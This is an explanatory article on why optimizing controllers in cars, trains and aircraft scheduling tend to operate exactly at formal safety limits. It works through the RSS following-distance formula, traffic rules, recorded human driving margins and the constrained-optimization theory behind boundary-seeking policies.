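# Controllers that settle exactly on formal safety limits

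## How a rule in words becomes a number for a controller

An automated controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures the state of a machine and sets its next action, such as how hard a car brakes, how much fuel a burner receives or how fast a production line runs. Designers build many of these controllers to optimize, meaning they choose the action that scores highest on some measure of speed, throughput or output while staying within safety limits. People usually write safety rules in words, such as "keep a safe distance", and somebody has to turn the words into a number before a controller can follow them. An optimizing controller then often operates exactly at that number, without the safety margin that many human operators leave.

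A car follows another on a motorway, both at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and the rule sets a minimum gap of 30 metres. The designers want the road to carry as many cars as possible, so they give the controller a higher score for a smaller gap. At this speed, a lane of five-metre cars carries about 1,640 cars an hour with 50-metre gaps and about 2,570 with 30-metre gaps. Because the score includes no reward for extra distance, the controller closes the gap to 30 metres and keeps it there for the rest of the journey, which the rule allows.

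The 30 metres is the threshold, or limit, that the formal rule sets. Slack is the distance between the actual value and the threshold at a given moment, so a car 42 metres behind its leader has 12 metres of slack. A margin is slack that an operator keeps on purpose or by habit. A controller rides the limit when it operates with slack at or near zero much of the time because its objective rewards that. Mathematicians call a constraint active when it holds with equality at the best solution. The constraint's multiplier is the amount the objective would gain from loosening it by one unit. In this lane, reducing the required gap by one metre would let about 75 more cars through each hour.

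### Two kinds of optimizing controller

A planning controller works out its actions while it runs, using a model of how the machine and its surroundings will move. Several times a second, it generates possible courses for the next few seconds, discards those that the model predicts would break a constraint, scores the rest, and carries out the first step of the best one. Then it measures again and repeats the process. A constraint that the solution must satisfy, even if that means less reward, is called a hard constraint.

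Reinforcement learning moves most of the calculation into a training phase, which produces a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that assigns an action to each state. During training the program tries actions, mostly in simulation, and after each step receives a reward, a number for how well the step went. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a common design in which a function scores the long-term quality of every available action and the policy takes the highest-scoring one. Such a policy will choose an action that scores a fraction of a per cent better even if it leaves far less room, unless the score includes room.

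A designer can write a safety rule into the reward or keep it separate. The standard framework for keeping it separate is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action; "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second number for each step, the cost, and a cost budget, which is the total expected amount of violation that the problem permits. Write r for reward, c for cost, K for the budget and γ for a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. The training algorithm then looks for the policy that

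maximizes E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ K,

where E stands for the average over many runs. In the car example the cost could be 1 for every tenth of a second that the gap is under 30 metres. With a budget of 5 per trip and no discounting, the car may spend half a second per trip below the minimum, on average. One policy can meet that budget by falling short for half a second on every trip. Another can meet it by keeping the gap on 99 trips and tailgating for 50 seconds on the hundredth. Anyone approving a learned controller therefore needs to know whether "the constraint" in its documentation is a hard constraint or a budget, and if it is a budget, over what the designers averaged.

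### From "safe distance" to a formula

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) separates explicit traffic rules, such as speed limits and stop signs, from implicit ones, such as keeping a safe distance or driving cautiously where a parked van could hide a pedestrian. A programmer can copy an explicit rule almost directly, but implicit rules vary with local custom. Weast says that what counts as a safe distance may differ between Germany and Italy.

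The best-known attempt to formalize the implicit rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They started from the duty of care in tort law, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others, and looked for conditions precise enough to support a mathematical proof. When one car follows another in a single lane, RSS defines the gap as safe if the cars would not collide in a bad but plausible sequence of events. The leader suddenly brakes, and the follower takes some time to react, at worst accelerating during that time, before it brakes to a stop.

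Let v be the follower's speed and u the leader's, ρ the reaction time, a the follower's greatest acceleration during that time, b the braking that the follower will at least achieve, and B the hardest braking expected of the leader. The minimum gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. In the example that runs through all the sections, both cars travel at 25 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 s, the acceleration during the reaction is 2 m/s², the follower brakes at 6 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s².

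| Part of the formula | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance covered at the original speed during the reaction time | 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance from accelerating during the reaction time | ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m |
| (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b | The follower's braking distance, from the slightly higher speed | 26² ÷ 12 = 56.3 m |
| − u² ÷ 2B | The leader's braking distance, which counts in the follower's favour | − 25² ÷ 16 = − 39.1 m |
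| d | Minimum gap | 30.0 m |

Dividing the gap by the follower's own speed gives the time gap, here 1.2 seconds.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, shows case by case why this is enough. Because the leader brakes harder than the follower (b is smaller than B), the distance between them is smallest either at the start or when the follower comes to rest. If the cars are apart at both moments, they are apart throughout. With equal starting speeds, as here, the gap shrinks until the follower stops.

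The 30.0-metre minimum gap is the difference between the follower's stopping distance, 69.1 metres, and the leader's, 39.1 metres. A car that starts at exactly this gap, with zero slack, and meets the full worst case stops with its bumper against the leader's. Leaders seldom brake that hard, so the car usually has plenty of room ahead. But the protection depends on the assumed values, and the proof no longer applies if the leader brakes harder than 8 m/s². Engineers call a system brittle when a small departure from the assumed conditions causes a large loss of safety.

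The minimum gap depends heavily on the values chosen. Hasuo gives a sample set with a quicker reaction (0.3 s) but gentler braking by the follower (4 m/s²), which he describes as the maximum comfortable rate. At 25 m/s, those values yield 50.4 metres instead of 30.0. Reaction time matters nearly as much, since raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 s in the running example lengthens the minimum gap to 47.7 metres. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) calculate one safe distance for local computing and another for remote computing, because their test car can hand its route planning to a remote server over a wireless link, which slows its response. The car prepares to switch back to its own computer when the gap falls below the distance for remote computing.

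Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that these values trade safety against usefulness. If B is infinite, the follower must treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still. In the example that means a gap of 69.1 metres, which they consider incompatible with a normal flow of traffic. Weast makes the same point with a race car, arguing that a vehicle that had to allow for the best brakes on any road would always stay far behind the car ahead. Both papers use "reasonable" assumptions about other drivers instead, and in the 2017 paper Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask regulators to set the values. Until regulators do, the manufacturer chooses them, and a more optimistic figure for its own brakes gives a shorter minimum gap, so an approver has to examine the four values as closely as the formula.

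### How the law words speed and distance

Traffic law for people combines fixed numbers with instructions to use judgment. Rule 124 in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a section of The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, forbids drivers to exceed the speed limit and cites the relevant statutes. Rule 125 calls the limit "the absolute maximum" and warns that driving at that speed may be unsafe in the conditions. It lists occasions for slowing down, including bends, bad weather, darkness and the presence of children or cyclists. Rule 146 includes the instruction "do not treat speed limits as a target". Neither Rule 125 nor Rule 146 cites a statute, although driving dangerously or without due care is itself an offence.

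In US law, the "basic speed rule" is a duty to drive no faster than conditions allow, whatever the posted limit. The Hong Kong Transport Department similarly tells drivers always to take the prevailing conditions into account, and never to drive too fast to stop well within the distance they can see is clear.

Rule 126 of The Highway Code contains two standards for following distance, one stricter than the other. The "safe rule" is never to get closer than the overall stopping distance, which ignores the leader's braking distance. The more familiar standard is a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, or 50 metres at 25 m/s. Drivers should at least double that gap on wet roads and may need up to ten times as much on ice. Someone programming a controller from this rule has to decide which standard to use as the threshold and what the car should measure to establish that a road is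 wet.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets numerical limits for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without driver input on motorway-type roads. Its table of minimum time gaps for cars runs from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, with larger values for buses and heavy goods vehicles. At 60 km/h the minimum gap for a car is 26.7 metres, whereas the RSS formula with the example's values gives 17.2 metres. A car that satisfied only the formula could therefore follow more than nine metres closer than the regulation allows. If another vehicle cuts in, the system must restore the gap at the next opportunity without harsh braking, so the table applies to steady following and allows brief shortfalls.

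The United Nations table stops at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the system has to comply with the minimum distances of the country where it is driving. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the manufacturer therefore has to work from national rules again, such as the two-second advice.

| "Safe distance" at 25 m/s | Gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, values of the running example | 30.0 m | 1.2 s |
| Two-second advice in The Highway Code, dry road | 50 m | 2.0 s |
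| RSS, sample values from Hasuo | 50.4 m | 2.0 s |
| RSS, example values, leader treated as stationary | 69.1 m | 2.8 s |
| Minimum advice in The Highway Code, wet road | 100 m | 4.0 s |

Other regulators have kept their rules in words. The European Union's 2022 performance requirements for fully automated vehicles call for "safe speeds" and "appropriate distances from other road users" without giving a figure for either. A forthcoming, broader UN regulation on automated driving will require automated systems to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe a draft that relies on the manufacturer's safety case (its documented argument that the system is safe) and on monitoring in service more than on strict pass/fail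 criteria. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft to member countries on 30 July 2026, and it becomes law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Under rules like these, the manufacturer has to convert the words into numbers, and an approver has to look for those numbers in the manufacturer's engineering files instead of the regulation.

### What the number captures and what it leaves to judgment

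A formula such as RSS has an advantage over "keep a safe distance". Hasuo stresses that an RSS condition refers only to present quantities, so a computer can check it instantly, and that a proof connects it to the absence of a later collision. An auditor can run the same check on a driving log. The formula accounts for both speeds, the reaction time and the brakes more consistently than a driver who counts the seconds between cars passing a lamp post.

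The single-lane formula reflects only its inputs. It has no term for a lorry close behind, a driver ahead who has been erratic, or an error in the measured distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different braking values for wet roads, ice and snow, but someone has to supply those values and the car has to recognise the conditions.

The number also doesn't specify how far beyond the minimum distance a car should stay. In Mobileye's description, the car brakes the moment the distance drops below the minimum and continues until it has restored a safe distance or stopped. Any distance above the minimum satisfies the formula, so 31 metres and 80 metres are equally acceptable. Similarly, a programmer who enters "speed ≤ 70 mph" has encoded rule 124 but left out rules 125 and 146, including the warning against treating the limit as a target. Human drivers choose their distance by habit,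 and Weast notes that they often follow too closely to be sure of stopping. An optimizing controller chooses the distance that best meets its objective, which is the minimum if the objective rewards closeness.

Designers have three main ways to put a margin back. Tightening gives the controller a stricter hard limit than the rule states, for instance 35 metres where the rule requires 30. Penalty shaping lowers the reward as the system nears the threshold or moves further past it. A shield is a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break the rule. Weast proposes this role for RSS itself, as a check on a car's decision-making AI.

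## How much margin human operators keep

A controller that settles at 30 metres removes a human margin only if people were keeping one, and recorded traffic gives limited support for that premise. On highways, the typical driver stays a few metres beyond the example's minimum gap, but a large minority follow more closely than that minimum, and free-flowing traffic commonly exceeds the speed limit. Train drivers, by contrast, consistently drive below the speed their signalling system permits.

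### Following distance on the road

NGSIM, a public record of American motorway traffic, includes the position of each vehicle on a 500-metre stretch of Interstate 80 near San Francisco, ten times a second, for 45 minutes of one afternoon in April 2005. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, extracted 1,341 events from it in which one vehicle followed another in the same lane for more than 15 seconds. They fitted a lognormal distribution to the headways, in which the logarithm of the headway is normally distributed with a mean of 0.4226 and a standard deviation of 0.4365.

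The median headway is therefore e^0.4226, or about 1.5 seconds. The share of headways below h seconds equals the share of a standard normal distribution below z = (ln h − 0.4226) ÷ 0.4365.

| Headway h | ln h | z | Share of headways below h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0 | −0.97 | 17% |
| 1.2 s | 0.182 | −0.55 | 29% |
| 1.4 s | 0.336 | −0.20 | 42% |
| 2.0 s | 0.693 | 0.62 | 73% |

The 1.2-second time gap in the running example corresponds to a headway of 1.4 seconds, so the relevant share is about 42%, not the 29% in the 1.2-second row. Headway is the time between the leader's and the follower's arrival at the same point, so it includes the time the leader's own length takes to pass. At 25 m/s, a 30-metre gap plus a five-metre car takes 1.4 seconds to pass. The headway is also 1.4 seconds at 10 m/s, where the RSS formula with the example's values gives a minimum gap of 9.1 metres and the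 car adds another five.

Congestion probably inflates that share. The recording covers the build-up and peak of an afternoon rush hour, when other cars soon move into a long gap. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, used a larger record that excludes slow traffic. It comes from 98 cars in and around Michigan, each with a forward-facing camera, and contains 161,009 periods in which a driver followed another car for more than 50 seconds at over 10 m/s. They calculated each driver's average time gap. The table converts their highway figures to the speed of the running example.

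| Highway drivers in Michigan | Time gap | Gap at 25 m/s | Slack against a 30 m minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver at the 25th percentile, average gap | 1.21 s | 30.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Median driver, average gap | 1.39 s | 34.8 m | 4.8 m |
| Driver at the 75th percentile, average gap | 1.60 s | 40.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Each driver's own 2.5th percentile, averaged over drivers | 0.44 s | 11.0 m | −19.0 m |

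Half the drivers thus average less than five metres of slack, and a quarter average practically none. The camera's error is up to 5% at 45 metres, or about two metres, which is a large part of the median driver's slack. On local roads the same drivers left more room, with a median of 2.03 seconds. The last row shows that an ordinary driver with a reasonable average still spends some of the time very close to the car ahead. A controller that always holds 30 metres leaves less room than cautious drivers do, but it prevents the 11-metre gaps.

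Most drivers keep no margin above the advised two-second gap. *Sharing the Road* (Huang, Wen and colleagues) examined 1,246 cases of one human driver following another on US highways, recorded by the sensors on Waymo's automated test cars. Time gaps stayed below two seconds at most speeds and did not lengthen as speed rose.

### How the gap varies between drivers and situations

In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues put 63 people in a driving simulator and varied the proportion of automated trucks in the surrounding traffic. Participants spent 28.5% of their following time at gaps under 1.5 seconds with 20% trucks, and 18.1% with 80% trucks. They kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars throughout, so the share fell because they followed trucks far more often, not because they became more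 careful. Differences between individual drivers accounted for 52–77% of the variance in the study's main outcomes.

The participants were aged 18 to 45, were recruited through a university, and wore virtual-reality headsets, in which people tend to underestimate distances. The absolute gaps may therefore not carry over to real roads. Even the direction of the truck effect is uncertain, since Chen and colleagues cite two on-road studies in which drivers followed trucks more closely than cars. The vehicle ahead also mattered in the Waymo recordings, where Huang, Wen and colleagues found that drivers left a longer time gap behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one once the leader exceeded 85 km/h. An average over all lead vehicles will therefore change when the mix of traffic changes, even if drivers' habits don't.

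Average margins hide the occasional, more cautious gaps that drivers leave. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 11 drivers follow a lead car on a closed track, for 109 runs in all, and examined the time gaps separately for each band of speed. The gaps fit a distribution with a bell-shaped core, which they interpret as routine following, and a long tail of occasional cautious gaps. Above roughly 24 km/h the tail lengthened, so the 95th percentile of distance rose much more steeply than the 5th, which rose roughly in proportion to speed. In recordings of 22 cars with adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a set distance to the car ahead, both percentiles instead rose in nearly straight lines, as they would if the system held almost the same time gap at every speed.

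On this account, much of the human margin consists of long gaps that drivers leave some of the time. Zhou and colleagues argue that these gaps absorb small disturbances before they spread down a line of cars. In their experiment, 25 human-driven cars damped out changes of speed, whereas a simulated line of cars with cruise control amplified them into stop-and-go waves. Because the experiment compared real drivers with a model calibrated on a single commercial system, it supports the mechanism but does not show how large the effect would be on a real road. The track data also cover only speeds up to 34 km/h.

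### Checking human driving against RSS

Two studies have compared recorded driving directly with the RSS formula, and their results seem contradictory at first. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi et al., 2019) translated the rules into a logic that a computer can check against a recording and applied it to 29 highway scenes. About 5.9% of the monitored trajectories violated the rules, or 12.3% with an added rule for pairs of cars that start out too close both lengthwise and sideways. *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* (Ahn and Kim, 2022) used drone recordings of German motorways and found that RSS required 10 to 30 metres more than drivers left.

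The definitions explain much of the difference. In the first study, a car violates RSS only if it is inside the minimum distance and then fails to respond properly, for example by not braking hard enough. The parameter values in that study (a 0.5-second reaction, 5.5 m/s² of acceleration, 4 m/s² of braking by the follower and 10 m/s² by the leader) give a minimum gap of 78 metres at 25 m/s. Hardly any of the Michigan drivers averaged a gap that long, so a count of every car inside it would have been far higher than 5.9%. The recordings were also short, averaging 6.8 seconds per car.

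Parameter values matter just as much. In one busy scene, Hekmatnejad and colleagues counted 204 violations with a response time of 0.5 seconds and 606 with 2 seconds. When they also changed the acceleration and braking values, the count for the same driving ranged from 20 to 902. Ahn and Kim assumed a one-second response, and their RSS minimum for two cars at 90 km/h is 55.7 metres, nearly twice the 30 metres in the running example. They consider the extra distance harmful to traffic flow, partly because the recorded drivers had no accidents. That is weak evidence that the shorter gaps are safe, because crashes are so rare that a few hours of motorway driving will usually include none, whatever the gaps.

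### Speed limits

On highways, human drivers often exceed the speed limit, so their margin is negative. Huang, Zhang and Peng analysed 321,945 trips by 2,468 drivers around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and estimated the average speed of free-flowing traffic on each section of road. On highways it was well above the posted limit, especially where the limit was low, such as 45 mph (72 km/h). On local roads it was very close to the limit. If speeds are spread evenly around that average, roughly half the drivers on a clear local road are speeding. This is an inference from averages for road sections, because the study does not report the share of drivers above the limit.

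A controller that holds exactly 70 mph in a 70 mph zone therefore drives at the limit but still more slowly than much of the traffic around it. The researchers describe this as a dilemma for automated cars, which would obstruct other drivers by obeying the law. It also means that approvers should look for the useful human habit of slowing down for rain, darkness or a bend, as The Highway Code advises. A speed averaged over a whole road section cannot reveal this habit, so speed data need to be separated by conditions before anyone can say how much margin the controller would remove.

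### Train drivers and the permitted speed

Railways provide the clearest evidence that operators keep a deliberate margin. The European Train Control System (ETCS) continuously calculates a permitted speed and shows it to the driver. This speed falls along a curve as the train approaches a stop or a slower section. *Defining and Evaluating the Comfort Braking Curve in European Train Control System* (Saoulidis, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports that Dutch drivers stay about four to five seconds short of this curve and 4 to 5 km/h below the recommended speed. At 140 km/h, a train travels about 156 metres in four seconds.

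Drivers gave Saoulidis several reasons for staying below the limit. Rails can be slippery with wet leaves, air brakes respond slowly, and hard braking can throw standing passengers off balance. An alarm sounds when the train exceeds the permitted speed by as little as 1 km/h, and first-class passengers seated behind the cab can hear it. Drivers also worry about being blamed after an incident if the recorded data show that they had been running continuously on the limit. Fear of blame does not influence an automatic controller, and the alarm does so only if a designer includes it in the controller's objective. The physical reasons apply to controllers and drivers alike.

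Drivers also keep less margin under pressure. The thesis describes an earlier simulator experiment in which researchers told drivers to follow the permitted curve as closely as they could. The drivers roughly managed it, but they could not sustain the effort. Drivers who are running late cut the margin too, so measurements of only punctual trains will overestimate the margin that drivers keep when they are late.

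Saoulidis studied the habit by reviewing earlier research, holding semi-structured interviews with drivers and other experts, and observing drivers in simulators at a training centre in Amersfoort and at the Dutch railway company NS in Utrecht. He then designed a gentler braking curve based on the drivers' behaviour and tested it in a computer simulation of the Amsterdam–Utrecht line. The simulation covered two types of passenger train on that one route. The figures for the margin come largely from earlier studies, one of which had nine drivers. Records from real journeys are scarce because only about a tenth of the Dutch network uses ETCS. The existence of the margin is well supported by both the interviews and the simulator observations, but its size in daily service is much less certain.

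Saoulidis notes that in automatic train operation, the functions that set speed and braking are specific to each supplier. Two suppliers could therefore satisfy the same ETCS limits with very different margins, and an approver would have to ask each of them how much margin it leaves.

### Spacing between aircraft

Air traffic controllers also aim for more than the minimum separation, because they cannot place an aircraft exactly. Standard calculations of runway capacity add a buffer to the minimum interval, equal to 1.65 times the standard deviation of the intervals between landings. This leaves about one pair of aircraft in twenty closer than the minimum. With a standard deviation of 18 seconds, the buffer is about 30 seconds.

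This is a planning assumption about controllers, not a measurement of what they do, but it makes explicit one reason people keep a margin, which is to allow for their own imprecision. A scheduling tool that reduced the standard deviation to 6 seconds would need a buffer of only 10 seconds for the same one-in-twenty rate of shortfalls. An automated system's greater precision can therefore justify removing the part of a human margin that covers imprecise execution, but not the part that covers outside surprises, such as a leader that brakes unusually hard.

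### Why the habit matters to the rule

A threshold can appear safe because few people operate at it. To estimate how many crashes a rule will allow, an analyst multiplies the share of time vehicles spend at each distance by the crash rate at that distance, and adds the results. An optimizing controller changes how much time vehicles spend at each distance even though the rule stays the same, so crash statistics from human traffic no longer measure how many crashes the rule allows.

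Suppose that in the running example the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. In the formula's worst case, the follower now needs a gap of 37.8 metres, or 1.5 seconds. In the distribution that Huang, Zhang and Peng fitted to their highway drivers, about a third of drivers on average are beyond that gap. In a fleet of controllers that keep exactly 30 metres, no car is. In gentler emergencies the same fleet would probably do better than people, because none of its cars would be following at 11 metres. The effect of replacing human drivers therefore depends on which kind of emergency is more common, and cannot be determined from an average gap.

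In a documented case from aviation, more precise navigation removed a protective spread in aircraft positions. Planners of oceanic routes judge separation standards with collision-risk models, which include the probability that two aircraft overlap sideways if one is at the wrong height. Older navigation equipment scattered aircraft across the width of a route. The safety calculation depended on this scatter, even though it came from imprecision rather than caution. Satellite navigation keeps aircraft almost exactly on the centreline, so one that strays to another's height is more likely to be directly in its path. The International Civil Aviation Organization responded with a procedure that lets crews fly up to two nautical miles right of the centreline, which deliberately restores some of the spread.

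Road rules contain thresholds of this kind too. According to Zhu and colleagues, Germany recommends a headway of 1.8 seconds but fines drivers only below 0.9, and Swedish police use 1 second. The lower German figure is the threshold for punishment, and drivers are expected to aim for a longer headway. A controller given 0.9 seconds as its limit would drive permanently at the edge of an offence. Engineers also plan for people to depart from rules. Huang, Zhang and Peng point out that the Highway Capacity Manual, a standard American reference, estimates the speed of free-flowing traffic at 5 mph above the posted limit.

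The RSS value for the leader's braking is also an assumption about how hard people brake. In the Michigan data, the threshold for each driver's hardest 2.5% of highway braking averaged 2.8 m/s², so ordinary braking is far below the example's 8 m/s². But emergency stops are too rare to affect a 2.5th percentile, and an automated leader may brake harder or sooner than a person would. The value needs rechecking as the vehicles ahead change.

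### Measuring the margin before replacing the operator

The following procedure uses the car example. For another machine, replace the gap with whatever quantity the rule limits.

1. Log both vehicles' speeds and accelerations and the bumper-to-bumper gap ten times a second, the rate that most of the road studies above used. Add an anonymous driver number, the type of vehicle ahead, the road type and posted limit, the weather and road surface, the light, the density of traffic, and whether the driver was behind schedule. Note the sensor's error at the distances that matter.

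2. Select periods in which one vehicle follows another in the same lane for at least 15 seconds with no cut-in. State the greatest distance that still counts as following. The Michigan study stopped at 90 metres and the Waymo study at 85, and a lower cut-off would remove the most cautious gaps from the record.

3. Calculate the slack at every moment, using the threshold for the current speeds. Store the raw measurements and the parameter values along with the result, so that someone can recalculate the slack if a regulator changes the assumed reaction time or braking.

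4. Divide the record into bands of speed, for instance 5 m/s wide, and within each band separate dry from wet roads, day from night, and cars from trucks ahead. Keep free-flowing and congested traffic apart. Some combinations will contain too little data to use, and the record should list them as unmeasured instead of borrowing a figure from fair weather.

5. For each driver and condition, record the 2.5th, 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of slack, and the share of time with slack below zero. Then report how each of these figures varies across drivers. Pooling all the measurements would let the people who drove most dominate the result. Ten readings a second also create an illusion of plenty: with 63 drivers, the most extreme 5% are about three people.

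6. Compare the result with a second, independent source. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) did this for Waymo's published data, using separate recordings from Phoenix. There, automated cars moving off in a queue behind human drivers kept headways of around 2 seconds with hardly any variation, a figure lower than any in Waymo's own dataset.

7. Finish the first round of measurement before the controller enters service, and repeat it afterwards. Chen and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which people shortened their own headways when driving beside closely spaced automated vehicles, so a baseline taken later may already include the controller's influence.

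## When the best policy lies exactly on the limit

Measuring the human margin shows how much slack a new controller could remove. Whether the controller will remove it depends on its objective and limits, and a designer can often work this out on paper before training.

### The value of one metre

In the running example, a gap of 34 metres cannot be the best choice, because 33 metres is also legal and scores higher. The same comparison rules out every gap above 30 metres, and the limit rules out every gap below 30, so the best gap is exactly 30 metres. This is true whether the controller gains a thousandth of a point or a hundred points for each metre closer, as long as nothing else in the objective favours distance.

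*Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, explains the multiplier as the price a firm would pay for one more unit of a raw material. In the lane of traffic, the equivalent of the raw material is permission to drive closer. Shortening the minimum gap by one metre lets about 75 more cars through each hour when the minimum is 30 metres, but only about 30 more when it is 50 metres. The commercial case for removing another metre therefore grows as the limit gets shorter.

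Complementary slackness connects the multiplier to the slack: at the best solution, at least one of them is zero. Boyd, in *ConvexOptimizationI-Lecture09*, a Stanford lecture, derives it with a short chain of inequalities. Let f(g) be the score at gap g and μ the multiplier, which is never negative. Add to the score a payment of μ for every metre of slack, which gives f(g) + μ(g − 30). If the score is concave, meaning that its graph never curves upward, some value of μ makes the highest total over all gaps, legal or not, equal to the highest legal score. Writing g* for the best legal gap,

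f(g*) = max [f(g) + μ(g − 30)] ≥ f(g*) + μ(g* − 30) ≥ f(g*).

The equality holds by the choice of μ. The first inequality holds because a maximum is at least as large as the value at any single gap, and the last because neither μ nor the slack of a legal gap is negative. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so μ(g* − 30) must be zero. (The count of cars per hour does curve upward, but the gap-by-gap comparison already settles that case.)

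A competing aim can change the result. Suppose each metre closer earns one point, but passengers dislike short gaps because the car brakes more often. The designers therefore subtract C ÷ g points for discomfort, which makes the score −g − C ÷ g. Without a limit, the best gap is the square root of C, where the points gained by moving slightly closer equal the points lost to added discomfort.

| Weight on comfort (C) | Best gap with no limit | Gap with a 30 m limit | Slack | Multiplier, points per metre |
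|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | As close as possible | 30 m | 0 m | 1.00 |
| 400 | 20 m | 30 m | 0 m | 0.56 |
| 1,600 | 40 m | 40 m | 10 m | 0 |

With a weight of 400, the comfort term reduces the multiplier by almost half but doesn't change the gap. No weight up to 900 changes the gap. A designer who includes comfort, fuel or brake wear in the objective therefore can't assume that the controller will keep a margin.

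A designer can test for this by adding up how much every term in the objective changes when the gap shrinks slightly below the threshold. The controller will settle exactly on the limit if the total is a gain, and keep a longer gap if it is a loss. This test is conclusive when the score is concave. Otherwise, a much longer gap might score better than 30 metres even if the test shows a gain, so the designer should plot the whole curve.

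### The boundary theorem

A learned controller often has a cost budget instead of a hard limit, and its policy is too complicated to compare gap by gap. For this case, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It applies to constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, where at least one policy meets the budget K. If every policy that is best without the budget exceeds it, then every policy that is best with the budget has an expected cost of exactly K.

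The proof uses the occupancy measure, which is the share of its time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. For state s and action a,

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)(P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …),

where Pₜ is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. For episodes of fixed length, *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) instead counts the expected number of visits, without discounting.

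Total expected reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Expected cost has the same form, with c in place of r. Both are linear in the shares, so blending the shares of two policies blends their rewards and costs in the same proportion. Each blend corresponds to a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total share of time in s. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) credits this correspondence to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained decision processes.

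With these facts, the proof is a contradiction in four steps.

1. Suppose that policy A is the best policy within the budget and that its expected cost is below K.

2. Let B be a policy that would be best without the budget. By assumption, B costs more than K. B also earns strictly more than A, since otherwise A would be a best policy without the budget too, and the assumption rules out any such policy that meets the budget.

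3. Blend the two, with a share w of B and 1 − w of A. For any w above zero, the blend earns more than A. Its cost stays within the budget as long as w is no larger than (K − cost of A) ÷ (cost of B − cost of A), which is a positive number.

4. The blend therefore meets the budget and earns more than A, so A was not the best policy after all.

The car example has a budget of 5 per trip, equal to half a second of following at under 30 metres. If policy A uses 2 per trip and scores 100, while policy B uses 50 and scores 124, then B's share of the blend can be at most (5 − 2) ÷ (50 − 2), or one sixteenth. At that share, the blend scores 101.5 and uses exactly 5 per trip on average. One way to implement it is to use A on 15 trips out of 16 and B, which tailgates for five seconds, on the other.

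Blending also explains why reward falls faster as the budget tightens. An equal blend of the best policies for budgets of 15 and 35 stays within a budget of 25, so the best policy for 25 must earn at least the average of their rewards. Cutting the budget from 25 to 15 therefore loses at least as much reward as raising it from 25 to 35 gains. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained one method under these three budgets in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe learning methods, and found the same asymmetry.

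The theorem covers all policies, including random ones. The best policy for a constrained problem may have to be random, as both papers on occupancy measures note. A controller that could only follow A or B outright would choose A and leave 3 units of budget unused. Some learning algorithms blend by design. When no single setting meets the budget exactly, the algorithm in Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, mixes the settings just above and just below the budget so that the estimated cost equals it.

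Fan and colleagues also limit how far the theorem applies to neural networks. Blending the shares of two policies differs from averaging the parameters of two networks, so the result applies only if the network can represent a policy as good as the true optimum. Even then, training may stop at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

### Riding a distance and riding a budget

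A controller with a hard minimum gap of 30 metres settles at exactly 30 metres and never breaks the rule. If the limit is instead a budget of expected violations, the controller can settle at that limit by breaking the rule as often as the budget permits. It may still keep a much larger gap most of the time. For example, a car that keeps 45 metres on the open road but drops below 30 for half a second at each trip's one busy junction has used its whole budget of 5.

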